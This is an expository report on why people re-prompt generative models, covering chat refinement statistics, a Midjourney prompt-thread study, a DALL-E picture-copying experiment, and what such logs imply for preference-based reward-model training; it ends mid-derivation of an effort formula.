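# What repeated prompting shows about the difficulty of specifying what people want from AI

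## Why people prompt again: four causes that look alike

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or code in response to a written request, called a prompt. Instead of keeping the first answer, people often write another prompt that adds a detail, changes a word, objects to something, or rephrases the request. Researchers in human–computer interaction study this behaviour mostly to build better tools. It also matters for how companies train models, because much of that training treats a prompt and a preferred answer as a record of what somebody wanted.

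Suppose a baker asks an image model for "a friendly logo for a bakery called Crumb" and gets a pale blue loaf with a smile and the name underneath in fat round letters. She writes "warmer colours", and the loaf turns orange. She then writes "no lettering". Finally she tries "flat vector emblem, ear of wheat, white background" and keeps the result. Her four prompts make up a *thread*, a run of prompts by one person aimed at one output.

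She could have written "warmer colours" for any of four reasons. Her shopfront may be ochre, and she forgot to mention it. She may not have thought about colour until the blue loaf struck her as cold. She may have felt that "friendly" already covered it, and the model got that wrong. Or she may have noticed that the model puts a face on the bread when she asks for "friendly" but reliably follows words about colour.

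"No lettering" is even harder to interpret. Taken literally, it means she doesn't want a name on the logo, but she may want one very much and have concluded that this model's lettering is hopeless and she should pay a sign painter instead. In that case, anyone who reads the thread afterwards will wrongly conclude that she didn't want a name.

*Intent* here means the conditions an output must meet for the person to accept it as what they wanted. *Underspecification* means leaving something that matters out of a request, so that several different outputs fit its words. The ochre shopfront is an *unexpressed preference*, something the person already wants but has not said. The baker who discovers that she dislikes cold blue started with an *unformed preference*, because she had not decided about colour but would care once she saw some options. A *model error* is a failure to do what the prompt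 said. *Prompt adaptation* means changing how one writes prompts to suit what a particular model responds to.

In principle, one can tell these causes apart by asking questions. If the baker could have said what colour she wanted before she saw any picture, her preference was unexpressed. If she would have had no answer then but minded later, it was unformed. If her prompt already contained the condition, the model made an error. If she would have worded the request differently for a human designer, she was probably adapting to the model. Only the baker can answer most of these questions, and she may not remember.

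Adaptation also differs in kind from the other causes because it concerns how the user words the request, rather than something missing from the request or wrong with the output. It therefore usually occurs alongside another cause. For example, if the model gets the lettering wrong and the user rewords the prompt to work around the error, that single revision has two causes.

Most of what a prompt leaves out never causes a revision. The baker did not say how many grains the ear of wheat should have because any reasonable number will do, which makes the number an *open detail*. But an open detail and an unformed preference look identical in the first request, and the difference may emerge only when the person sees a version they can't stand.

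Real threads have the same ambiguity. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) sorts students' messages to ChatGPT and puts the follow-up "no i mean without using boolean" in a category for repairs after ChatGPT misread the student. If the first message had already ruled out booleans, that was a model error. If it hadn't, the student was stating the preference for the first time, even though "i mean" implies a correction.

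### How often people refine

For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used one of its Claude models to classify 9,830 conversations on its chat site from a single week in January 2026. In 85.7% of them, people iterated and refined, which Anthropic defines as building on earlier exchanges to improve the work rather than accepting the first response and moving to a new task.

The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it doesn't show how often people refine their prompts in general. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 60% of conversations in WildChat and over 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two older public collections of chat logs, consist of a single prompt and reply. Some of those people got what they wanted, and others presumably gave up.

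The definition matters as much as the sample. Jin and colleagues recruited 1,058 people online and gave them ten minutes for each of two tasks they chose themselves. Participants recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply, in notes the models did not see. The researchers labelled 57.0% of the users' messages as extending or deepening the earlier task and only 2.9% as retrying or revising it. Even if every retry fell in a different conversation, only about 12% of conversations would contain one, far below Anthropic's 85.7%. Both figures can be right because Anthropic's category includes much of what Jin and colleagues call extension.

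The private notes make the low figure look less reassuring, though. Roughly a quarter of the reactions people wrote down were complaints: the reply missed the point, or had the wrong style, or covered too much or too little. Yet whatever the reaction, people's next message usually extended the conversation. A message that looks like progress can carry an objection. (Having to write down one's reactions may sharpen them, as the researchers acknowledge, so the quarter could be high for ordinary use.)

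Researchers disagree about what a high rate of refinement means. Anthropic treats it as a mark of skill, because conversations with refinement also contained about twice as many of the other behaviours on its list, such as questioning the model's reasoning. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, treat a long exchange as a sign of difficulty. They asked 26 college students to report on their own ChatGPT conversations, and the students judged conversations with several turns to have failed 2.5 times as often as those with one. The pilot is small and the students picked which conversations to report, but a bigger study wouldn't settle the disagreement, because a hard task produces both a longer conversation and more chances to question the model, and neither count shows why people prompted again.

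The number of prompts also depends on the product. In its Economic Index report for June, Anthropic (2026) compared people who asked for blog posts or articles in its chat products with people who made similar requests in Claude Code, a tool in which the model works through longer tasks on its own. The median conversation in the chat products took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Claude Code users handed over more of the decisions, so their lower number of prompts is weak evidence that they had a clearer idea of what they wanted.

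*When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that 44.4% of people who used a live design assistant's chat reformulated a request, compared with 33.1% of people who searched a gallery. A new query in the gallery mostly meant that the results were irrelevant, while in the chat it mostly meant that the person had seen a design and wanted a change, such as "make it bluer". The study therefore counts failed searches separately from corrections to generated designs. This is a real improvement, but "make it bluer" could still be something the person had wanted all along or something they had only just thought of.

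Prompt adaptation is the hardest cause to see in counts like these because it develops over months. In an earlier Economic Index report, from March, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months before with newer users. The longer-term users iterated more and were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference in success was about 4 points after controlling for task, model, country and other factors. People may have learned how to ask, but the results fit equally well with early adopters being unusual or disappointed users having left before the comparison, and Anthropic raises both possibilities.

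### Why the first prompt falls short

Older theories of computer use barely covered cases where users hadn't yet worked out what they wanted. The standard vocabulary dates from the 1980s and comes from Hutchins, Hollan and Norman's *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*. Norman's *gulf of execution* is the distance between what a user intends and the actions a system offers for expressing it, as when you want a heading in bold and can't find the button. The related *gulf of evaluation* is the difficulty of working out what the system did in response.

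Norman also divided an interaction into seven stages, from setting a goal through acting to judging the result. The second stage is forming an intention. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) points out that designers mostly took this stage for granted, and had good reason to. Someone who clicks the bold button has already decided on bold. A language model has no such button. The person can type anything, so the gulf of execution narrows, and the work shifts to the earlier stage of deciding what to type.

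They call the new difficulty the *gulf of envisioning*: the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with them. Their example is a retirement toast. "Write a toast for Taylor" will get you a toast. A good one needs to know that Taylor is your best friend, that you have five minutes, that you want one joke, and that golf comes into it. The gulf has three parts, which are easiest to keep straight as questions. (The paper gives them names, but two of its authors, Subramonyam and Seifert (2025), in *Envisioning*, later swapped two of the labels.)

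A request to cut a two-page text to one page doesn't specify which points and nuances to keep, even though it sounds complete. A human writer would have to make those choices, but a person who hasn't worked through the task in their head hasn't made them yet. Much of what this reference calls unformed preference comes from these unmade choices.

Unexpressed preferences and prompt adaptation both concern how to instruct the model. Even someone who knows what they want has to put it into words, and small changes in wording can change the output a good deal.

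The remaining question is what to expect from the output. When you write a toast yourself, you plan, draft and revise it, and by the end you have a standard to judge it by. Someone who types one line and receives a finished text has to judge it without that standard. Subramonyam and colleagues think such people will struggle to say whether the model could do better, or how. This difficulty doesn't match any of the four causes, and it can prevent a second prompt, so a thread may end early because the person couldn't tell that anything was missing.

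Their account also gives a sensible reason for starting with a bad prompt: reacting to a draft often takes less effort than envisioning everything in advance. So the baker may know she wants ochre and still leave it out, expecting to fix the colour on the second try. But they also note that people fixate on the first example they see and polish it, when a quite different answer might have suited them better. The argument rests on earlier research into writing, design and problem-solving, and on an analysis of three existing interfaces. It explains how the difficulties could arise but does not measure how much each contributes to the number of prompts people write.

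### What interfaces assume about the person

Anyone who builds a tool on top of a generative model has to assume, knowingly or not, why people prompt again. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) set out to catalogue these assumptions in *How Systems Treat Intent*. They searched eleven venues for human–computer interaction research for papers published between January 2016 and August 2026, and found 1,352 records. Two of them screened titles and abstracts and agreed to drop 977. They read the other 375 in full, rejected 182, and added five that the search had missed. That left 198 papers, each presenting a system that helps people with open-ended work such as writing, coding or design.

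For every system they asked what its design presupposes about the details a user has not specified. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

- *Underexpressed*: the user has a specific answer in mind and hasn't conveyed it. In Gensors, a tool for building visual alerts, a parent may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" and be unable to spell out the criteria.
- *Indeterminate*: no answer exists yet, but the user isn't indifferent and would accept some options and reject others. ImaginationVellum gives designers a canvas for the stage at which they have no fixed concept, and they find out what they are after by arranging sketches and images on it.
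- *Underconstrained*: any reasonable choice will satisfy the user. Sonora lets people add a sound to an audio scene by voice, and picks the volume and position itself if they don't mention them.

In this report's terms, these are unexpressed preferences, unformed preferences and open details. The scheme doesn't cover model error or prompt adaptation, because it describes what the user wants and has decided, not whether the system did as asked.

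Interfaces that look alike often address different gaps. VIVID and PersonaFlow both have users choose among several generated candidates. In VIVID, an instructor picks from four versions of a teaching dialogue the one closest to a purpose they already hold, so the choice expresses an existing preference. In PersonaFlow, users choose which simulated experts to keep for a research topic, and this helps create a preference because those experts shape the idea from then on. Follow-up questions also serve both purposes. One system uses them to clarify an ambiguous instruction about a layout, while CASEbot uses them to help a person with a vague health worry work out what they want to test.

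A menu of four options doesn't help an instructor whose answer isn't among them. The failure is less visible when the user is undecided, because they will pick something, even though a different menu would have led them to want something else. Ram and colleagues found that almost none of the systems they examined distinguish a tentative choice from a firm one.

The reviewers coded what each design assumes, based on the paper describing it, and they acknowledge that they could not observe what users were thinking. They double-coded 50 papers to settle their definitions, then split the other 148 between them, which leaves room for individual judgement on the distinction that is hardest to draw. They give no count for each gap, saying only that the indeterminate and underconstrained kinds together account for a large part of the collection. The review therefore shows that designers need all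 three categories, but not how often real people fall into each.

### What a comparison records

Training a model involves a similar bet, with less opportunity to notice a mistake. *Learning from human feedback* means training a model on people's judgements, choices, corrections or edits of its outputs. In the best-known version a person sees two answers, A and B, to the same prompt x and picks the better one. People cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers use the recorded choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r(x,A). The usual formula connecting scores to choices is:

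P(A preferred to B given x) = sigmoid(r(x,A) − r(x,B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Here, z is one answer's score minus the other's. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Then they train the original model to produce answers that score highly.

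The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A comparison therefore shows which answer is better but not whether either is acceptable. For example, the baker who would throw out both logos still has to pick one.

The larger problem is that x contains only what the person wrote and, in a longer chat, the conversation so far. "Warmer colours" becomes part of x at the next turn, but the ochre shopfront is included only if she mentions it.

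Suppose 100 bakers type the same request. Seventy want an emblem with no name on it, thirty want the name, and each would choose the kind they want 95% of the time. When their choices are pooled, the emblem wins about 68% of comparisons. The reward model that best fits this result scores the emblem about 0.75 higher, which represents a mild preference that none of the bakers holds. Training on that score pushes the model towards emblems for everybody. Collecting more comparisons of the same sort would only make the 0.75 estimate more precise.

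The bakers in this example judge their own logos, but often the person comparing the answers is a paid rater who didn't write the prompt. Ojewale and colleagues point out that a rater can prefer a response that the person who asked cannot use. When the prompt leaves out a condition, the rater has to fill it in and will tend to use their own.

How much damage this does depends on why the prompt fell short. If the model ignored something in the prompt, training on a comparison teaches the right lesson, because x contains the condition that the model broke. If the person left a preference unexpressed, training teaches an average over people who wanted different things. If the person hadn't yet formed a preference, comparing A with B may settle it, and later sections discuss the evidence that looking at outputs changes people's standards. If the person adapted the prompt to a particular model,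 x contains words chosen because they work on that model, and they may describe what the person wants rather badly.

Jin and colleagues tested whether models can infer what people leave out of their prompts. They gave three leading models of early 2026 the conversations from their study and asked them to infer the users' private reasons and reactions. A language model then graded the guesses against the users' actual notes on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means partial overlap. The average was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. Newer models may well do better, but several reasons often fit the same text. When two people type identical words for different reasons, reading the words more closely won't show which reason each person had.

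The same study roughly measured how useful the missing information is. The researchers had a model rewrite unsatisfactory replies, guided by either users' next messages or their private notes, and trained a small open model on each set of rewrites. On a standard test of instruction-following, adjusted for writing style, the version trained on rewrites guided by the notes won 48.1% of its comparisons, and the version trained on rewrites guided by the messages won 43.6%. Some of that gain may come from having more data, since the notes yielded about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction and the messages from the same conversations only 450.

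## 107,051 Midjourney threads: adding detail and learning the model's language

People can move between several tasks in one chat, which makes it hard to tell which prompts share an aim. Image prompts are easier to follow because people usually stay with one scene until they like the picture or give up. In its early years, Midjourney, a popular image generator, also ran largely through public channels on the chat platform Discord, where anyone could see the prompts and the resulting pictures. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023), in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, used one of these channels to study how prompts change within a thread.

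They copied 693,528 prompts posted between 23 January and 1 March 2023 in a channel for newcomers that experienced users also used. They dropped prompts that weren't in English, had a reference image attached, or had no text or no resulting picture. That left 169,620 prompts from 30,394 people.

Midjourney answered each prompt with a grid of four pictures. Users could then request a higher-resolution version of one, called an *upscale*. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat that request as a sign that the picture was good and matched what the user had in mind. Users upscaled a picture from 25% of the prompts.

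### Where one thread ends and another begins

The log doesn't show which prompts belong together, so the researchers needed a rule for grouping them into threads. In principle, a new thread starts when the prompt describes an entirely different scene or a fundamentally different subject. For example, changing a cat to a dinosaur starts a new thread, but changing a boy to a girl does not. To apply this to the whole collection, they took each pair of consecutive prompts and divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The prompts belong to the same thread if the result is above 0.3 or if one prompt contains the other.

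One researcher also split 500 prompts into threads by hand, and two others each did the same for 70 of them. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.815 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The automatic rule matched the hand-made threads with an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

The paper gives "the flash run" and "the flash, ezra miller, speed force" as consecutive prompts in one thread, but the automatic rule would split them because they share only two of seven distinct words (0.29). Any rule based on shared words is also biased against large changes. If a person sees a picture and decides they want something quite different, their next prompt will share few words with the last one and start a new thread. The threads therefore leave out the biggest changes of mind, which makes repeated prompting look more like polishing than it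 is.

The rule produced 107,051 threads with an average of 1.58 prompts each. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) grouped Midjourney prompts from the summer of 2022 by time instead, putting a person's consecutive prompts in the same session if they came within 30 minutes of each other. Those sessions averaged 10.19 prompts. The two figures don't conflict, because someone can attempt half a dozen pictures in one sitting.

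Thread length also varies by platform. Don-Yehiya and colleagues applied their word-overlap rule to part of DiffusionDB, a public collection of 14 million Stable Diffusion images and their prompts. They found that 105,644 prompts formed 14,927 threads, or about seven per thread. The figure of 1.58 comes from one Midjourney channel in one winter, so it is weak evidence of how persistent people are in general.

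### What sets the upscaled prompts apart

The researchers compared prompts that led to an upscale with prompts that did not. Most of their measures are simple counts, but two need explaining.

*Magic words* are words, such as "8K" or "highly detailed", that add no obvious content to a picture but that people include because other users say they improve the result. The researchers counted a word as magic if it appears at least 1,000 times in the prompts and is at least 100 times as common there as in Google's collection of scanned books. Their list has 175 entries.

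*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N words (strictly, word fragments), where p is the probability the model gave each word after reading the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N words)

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Lower values mean more predictable text. The researchers used GPT-2, a text model that OpenAI released in 2019.

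| Measure (average) | Upscaled | Not upscaled |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 16.67 | 14.78 |
| Words per sentence | 14.19 | 12.63 |
| Depth of grammatical structure | 6.19 | 6.00 |
| Share of magic words | 0.109 | 0.096 |
| Share of repeated words | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Perplexity | 2173 | 2855 |
| Concreteness, from 1 to 5 | 3.2628 | 3.2629 |

Every difference except the one in concreteness is statistically significant, but with 169,620 prompts even tiny differences will be. Don-Yehiya and colleagues say the effects are small. They also trained a model to predict from the prompt alone whether the user had upscaled a picture. It was right 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model given only the pictures was right 55.6% of the time.

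An upscale is also an imperfect sign of approval. The researchers point out that some people upscale a picture because it is hilariously bad, or to keep a record of their progress. Others may upscale an attractive picture that isn't what they asked for. In a separate collection of pictures rated for beauty, Xie and colleagues found that longer prompts went with slightly higher ratings. The correlation was 0.197, so length accounts for about 4% of the variation. Extra words may help a little just by making pictures prettier, regardless of what the person originally wanted.

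### A tiger logo in four prompts

One thread in the paper begins with the prompt "walking tiger from side simple vector clean lines logo 2d royal luxurious 4k". In the second prompt, the user adds a white background. In the third, the user changes the tiger from walking to running and adds "png", an image file format. In the fourth, the user makes the tiger "jumping running" with its mouth open, specifies gold and black as the colours, and removes "png".

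The user may have wanted a white background from the start, or may have thought of it only after seeing the first tiger with something behind it. The user seems to have been finding out what they liked as they changed walking to running to jumping, though they may have wanted a leaping tiger all along and found the early ones too calm. The log doesn't show which explanation is right in either case.

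The thread also shows a weakness in the magic-words measure. The prompt grows from 13 words to 23, but the only word the user adds from the magic list is "background", which is a real requirement. The list also includes "logo", "dinosaur" and "watercolor". The only listed word in the thread that fits the idea of a magic word is "4k", which was there from the first prompt. The user had picked up that habit earlier, from previous attempts or from other people. The measured share of magic words rises from 15% to 19% and then falls to 13%, but neither change comes from learning Midjourney's language.

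### Missing details or model-like language

To follow changes over time, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the 645 threads with at least ten prompts and averaged each measure at every position from the first prompt to the tenth. Prompts get longer and grammatically more complex, the share of repeated words rises, and perplexity falls. The share of magic words also rises overall, but it drops at first and fluctuates the most. These 645 threads are 0.6% of the total, and people who try ten times for one picture may not resemble the majority, who stop after one or two.

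In experiments dating back to the 1960s, pairs of people repeatedly described the same pictures to each other, and their descriptions became much shorter as they settled on shared names. Midjourney users' prompts grew longer instead. The model did not change in response to the user during a thread, so no shared shorthand could develop.

The researchers offer two explanations and think both apply. People may see the picture and realise they left something out, or they may learn which wording the model handles well.

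Length, words per sentence and grammatical depth support the idea of missing details. They are close to being one piece of evidence, because many prompts are a single unpunctuated string, so a longer prompt is often a longer "sentence" too. But the figures in the table suggest that most of the extra words are ordinary vocabulary. Upscaled prompts are about 1.9 words longer than the others, and multiplying average length by the average share of magic words gives about 1.8 magic words in upscaled prompts and 1.4 in the others. On that rough estimate, only about a fifth of the extra words are magic. The lack of a difference in concreteness does little to weaken this explanation, because concreteness is averaged over all the words in a prompt, and someone can add plenty of detail without changing the average.

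"Missing details" still covers both preferences people hadn't expressed and preferences they hadn't formed. When Xie and colleagues looked at consecutive prompts that differed by exactly one replaced word, the most common replacements included "man" with "woman", "woman" with "man", "red" with "blue" and "cat" with "dog". Someone who changes a cat to a dog is trying things out rather than adding a forgotten detail, and Xie and colleagues call such prompts exploratory. They also found people resubmitting an identical prompt more than 100 times, perhaps to see what other images the model would randomly produce.

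The evidence for model-like language is weaker. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that perplexity tends to fall as texts get longer, so adding details could lower it without any adaptation. Perplexity was also measured with GPT-2, so it can't show which prompts Midjourney follows easily. Users may repeat words to insist on something the model left out, which would make the repetition a workaround for a model error. When the researchers repeated the analysis on DiffusionDB, every trend held except the rise in magic words, the measure designed to capture this kind of language.

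*Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages* (2026) nevertheless cites the Midjourney threads as clear evidence that users add detail to their prompts and shift towards words the model responds to. The threads are better evidence of the added detail than of the shift in wording.

People do adapt to image models, but much of the evidence comes from outside individual threads. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, found that 28.5% of DiffusionDB prompts contain "artstation", a website where artists show their work, and about 15% name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Such words work only if the model's training data contained them. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, analysed over six million prompts from CivitAI, a site where people share variants of Stable Diffusion. Between October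 2023 and April 2024, the wording became more uniform as popular tags spread, which suggests that people learn much of a model's language from one another.

Some people may mean these tags literally, though, and type "cinematic" because they want a cinematic picture. McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024), in *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, found that over three million image prompts focused mostly on surface aesthetics.

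The interface also affects how much people write. *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI* (Torricelli, Martino and colleagues, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's Discord channels with Pick-a-Pic, a site that shows two pictures and, when the user chooses one, replaces the other with a new attempt at the same prompt. Average prompt length rose steadily on Stable Diffusion but stayed flat on Pick-a-Pic. The two groups of users may have differed in other ways, but people plausibly add words when words are the only control they have, which would partly explain the longer prompts.

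### Do prompts converge?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also split the threads into those whose last prompt is longer than the first and those whose last prompt is the same length or shorter. The first group starts with shorter prompts than the second, and both groups move towards a similar length. The researchers suggest that a certain range of lengths works well with Midjourney and that people gradually reach it, whether their first prompts are too short or too long.

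Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers formed the groups. If you roll a die twice, many times over, and set aside the pairs in which the second roll is higher, the first rolls in those pairs average 2.3, while the first rolls in the remaining pairs average 4.3. The sorting produces this gap, so it isn't evidence that dice converge. The researchers argue that their result isn't trivial, because stocks that rise during a day don't generally start out cheaper than stocks that fall. But a stock's price moves very little in a day compared with the price differences between companies, whereas one person's prompts can vary a lot in length.

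The end of the threads is more informative. The two groups of dice rolls swap places, with the pairs that rise finishing at 4.7 on average and the others at 2.7. The Midjourney groups finish at similar lengths, which suggests that lengths do vary less at the end of a thread than at the beginning. Comparing the spread of all first prompts with that of all last prompts would test this more directly.

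If long prompts do shrink, users must be doing more than adding missing details. They can shorten a prompt to suit the model without changing what they want. Midjourney's help page *Prompt Basics* warns that long lists and detailed instructions can confuse the process. It condenses a 25-word request for a drawing of California poppies to "Colored pencil illustration of bright orange California poppies". The shorter prompt drops "lots of", "blooming" and "vibrant" but otherwise describes the same picture. But a user might also cut a detail because the model kept getting it wrong, like the baker who gave up on lettering.

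From the threads alone, researchers can't tell which of these cases they are seeing, because they don't know what picture the person wanted. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), participants tried to reproduce a reference picture, so the researchers knew the target.

### Newer image models

People have to adapt their prompts to each new model, and the prompt vocabulary of early 2023 is already out of date. Maginative's *Midjourney V6* reported that when Midjourney released version 6, it told users to relearn how to prompt and to avoid "junk" words such as "award winning, photorealistic, 4k, 8k". The last three are on the 2023 list of magic words. With an early version of V8 in March 2026, Midjourney warned that the model might need "totally new prompting styles" and recommended longer, more specific prompts, although its help page favours short ones.

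The best evidence from a newer system suggests that people are using more ordinary language in their prompts. In *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 31,000 prompts for GPT-4o's image generator from posts on Twitter/X. These prompts were more fluent than those in older, keyword-heavy collections, with perplexity lower by a factor of about 1.2. Ge and colleagues conclude that people now prefer to write coherent instructions.

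That conclusion is in tension with the Midjourney study. Don-Yehiya and colleagues interpret falling perplexity as a drift towards the model's language, while Ge and colleagues interpret lower perplexity as a return to natural language. The two studies calculated perplexity with different text models, but both models learned from human writing, so a low score mostly means that the prompt resembles what people ordinarily write. Perplexity is therefore poor evidence for a special dialect, which further weakens the 2023 study's case.

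The new prompts aren't representative of everyday use, because people posted them for others to admire and a language model tidied them slightly during collection. They are also mostly finished prompts, without the failed attempts that led to them, so they can't show whether threads still get longer. The same posts include tips for getting the model to draw valid mazes or keep a person's face recognisable, so people are still adapting to it.

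In text chat, people may be adapting by saying less. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving the model to infer it.

### Which prompt belongs with the picture?

Logs like these seem to offer free training data, because people wrote the prompts and picked the pictures they liked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe the obvious way to use them, which is to take one picture from each thread that the user upscaled and one that they didn't, and attach the prompt that produced the upscaled one. A reward model can then learn from the pair as if someone had compared two answers to the same request.

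Don-Yehiya and colleagues worry that the accepted image is paired with wording the person has adapted to Midjourney over the thread, never with the plainer request they began with. A model trained on such pairs would get better at responding to wording that suited its predecessor. Its users would then have even more reason to write that way, and their logs would supply more of the same for the next round of training. The mechanism is plausible, but the researchers did not train a model on the data, so this remains a prediction.

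Another flaw in the pairing is that it can record a person's omission as a model error in the training data. If the tiger's designer upscaled only the last picture, it might be paired with the first one, with both judged by the final prompt. The first tiger would then lose for not being gold and black, though nobody had mentioned those colors when the model drew it.

Attaching the first prompt instead would keep the person's earlier wording, although in this thread even that contains "4k". It would also teach the model that a walking tiger should jump and have its mouth open. The first prompt is better when only the phrasing changed, and the last when the person added something they cared about. Many threads include both kinds of change, and the log has no labels to distinguish them.

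Wu and colleagues tried to clean DiffusionDB prompts by having ChatGPT rewrite them as plain sentences with fewer style words. They then generated new pictures from the rewritten prompts and paid people to rank the pictures. The rewriting removed many artist and website names and spared the raters some contradictory instructions. But in one example, ChatGPT rewrote a request for the goddess Isis as a high-fantasy Renaissance oil painting and left out the fantasy and the oil paint. The person may have included those words out of habit or because they mattered most.

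Other developers have used Midjourney users' choices without adjusting them. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for images on data that includes 331,955 Midjourney pictures, and they describe users' selections as "authentic user labels". They compare pictures generated from the same prompt, so an earlier picture isn't marked down for missing conditions the user added later. The Midjourney choices also have an advantage over paid ratings, because the person choosing wrote the prompt and knows what it left out. But the reward model receives only the prompt, so any reason the person left unstated is missing from the data.

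## Copying a picture with DALL-E: refinement when the goal is fixed

The Midjourney log doesn't show what picture anyone had in mind. Jahani, Manning and colleagues avoided this problem in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* by showing people a picture and asking them to copy it. The experiment used two generations of DALL-E, OpenAI's image model.

A visible target rules out most unformed preferences. Participants can't discover halfway through that they prefer warmer colours, because the researchers pay them to match the target. The target also settles details that people might otherwise leave open. If an ear of wheat in the target has eleven grains, a copy with nine is slightly worse, even though the baker wouldn't care. People still have to put the picture into words, the model may fail to follow those words, and people may learn to write in a way that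 suits the model.

### Fifteen pictures and three systems

In December 2023 the researchers recruited 2,059 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 1,893 met the conditions for inclusion in the plan the researchers had registered in advance. Each participant saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to send at least ten prompts. Everyone earned $4, and those whose best copy ranked in the top fifth earned another $8. The model kept no memory of earlier prompts, so each prompt had to describe the whole picture.

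The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting, without saying which. In the third system, a language model, GPT-4, rewrote each prompt before the image model received it, usually adding detail. OpenAI's service did this by default, and participants never saw the rewritten version. To get DALL-E 3 without rewriting, Jahani and colleagues put a hidden instruction in front of every prompt telling GPT-4 not to change it. GPT-4 still altered 59% of those prompts, though less heavily.

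To score the copies, the researchers used CLIP, a neural network trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. If a is the embedding of the target and b the embedding of the copy, their likeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

likeness = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical pictures score 1. Participants' average scores ran from 0.669 on the hardest target to 0.892 on the easiest. The same prompt produces a different picture each time, so the researchers generated ten pictures for every prompt and averaged the scores to keep one lucky picture from making a poor prompt look good.

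### How much of the gain came from the prompts

People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a small difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random DALL-E 3 prompt would score higher than a random DALL-E 2 prompt for the same target about 55% of the time.

The DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, so the gain could have come from the model or from the prompts. To separate the two, Jahani and colleagues ran both groups' saved prompts again on both models. These are the average scores, measured from the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2:

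| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Along the top row the words stay the same and only the model changes, so 0.0084 is the *model effect*. Down the right-hand column the model stays the same and only the prompts change. The researchers put that difference, the *prompting effect*, at 0.0079. The two effects make up 51% and 48% of the gain. (They don't add up exactly because the researchers estimated each one separately.)

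On DALL-E 2, the DALL-E 3 users' prompts had an advantage of only 0.0020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older model couldn't turn the extra detail in those prompts into a better picture. DALL-E 2 users therefore had little reason to keep adding detail, and someone reading their shorter prompts might wrongly conclude that they cared about fewer things.

This also means that "half" depends on the order of the changes. If you change the prompts first, they add 0.0020, and the better model then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total. Both orders are valid, and they give different splits because about 0.0060 of the gain appears only when the model and the prompts both change. The published split credits all of that 0.0060 to the prompts.

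The estimate of the prompting effect is also rough. Its p-value of 0.024 implies a plausible range of 0.001 to 0.015, or about 6% to 90% of the gain. Some of the effect may come from chance differences between the groups of people. A straight line Jahani and colleagues fitted to the scores puts the gap between the models at roughly 0.013 on the first try, before anyone had seen an output to adapt to. That is already larger than the model effect estimated from the replay. The gap then widens by about 0.001 with each try, which is the part that looks most like learning.

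### What people learned

Nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of the prompts in both groups, 48% with DALL-E 3 and 49% with DALL-E 2. The longer prompts therefore seem to describe more of the picture rather than add filler. For a picture of a woman with a shopping basket, one participant listed her blond hair, surgical mask, black gloves, white T-shirt and red basket. Another asked for a stock photo of a woman holding groceries "during the pandemic", mentioned only the gloves, and got a worse match.

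So much of what the paper calls prompt adaptation is people writing down what they could already see, once the model makes it worthwhile. The Midjourney threads also gave stronger evidence for added detail than for a special vocabulary. David Holtz, one of the researchers, puts more weight on the quirks of each model. In Columbia Business School's *Better AI Doesn't Always Mean Better Outcomes*, he says users need to learn a model's "idiosyncrasies" to get the best results. He may be right, but the paper acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show which changes in wording helped.

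The researchers' own formula doesn't predict that people will write more for a better model. They set the quality of a copy at 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capability, s is the person's skill and x is the effort that goes into the prompts. Each unit of effort costs the person a small amount, k. The best amount of effort is then:

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

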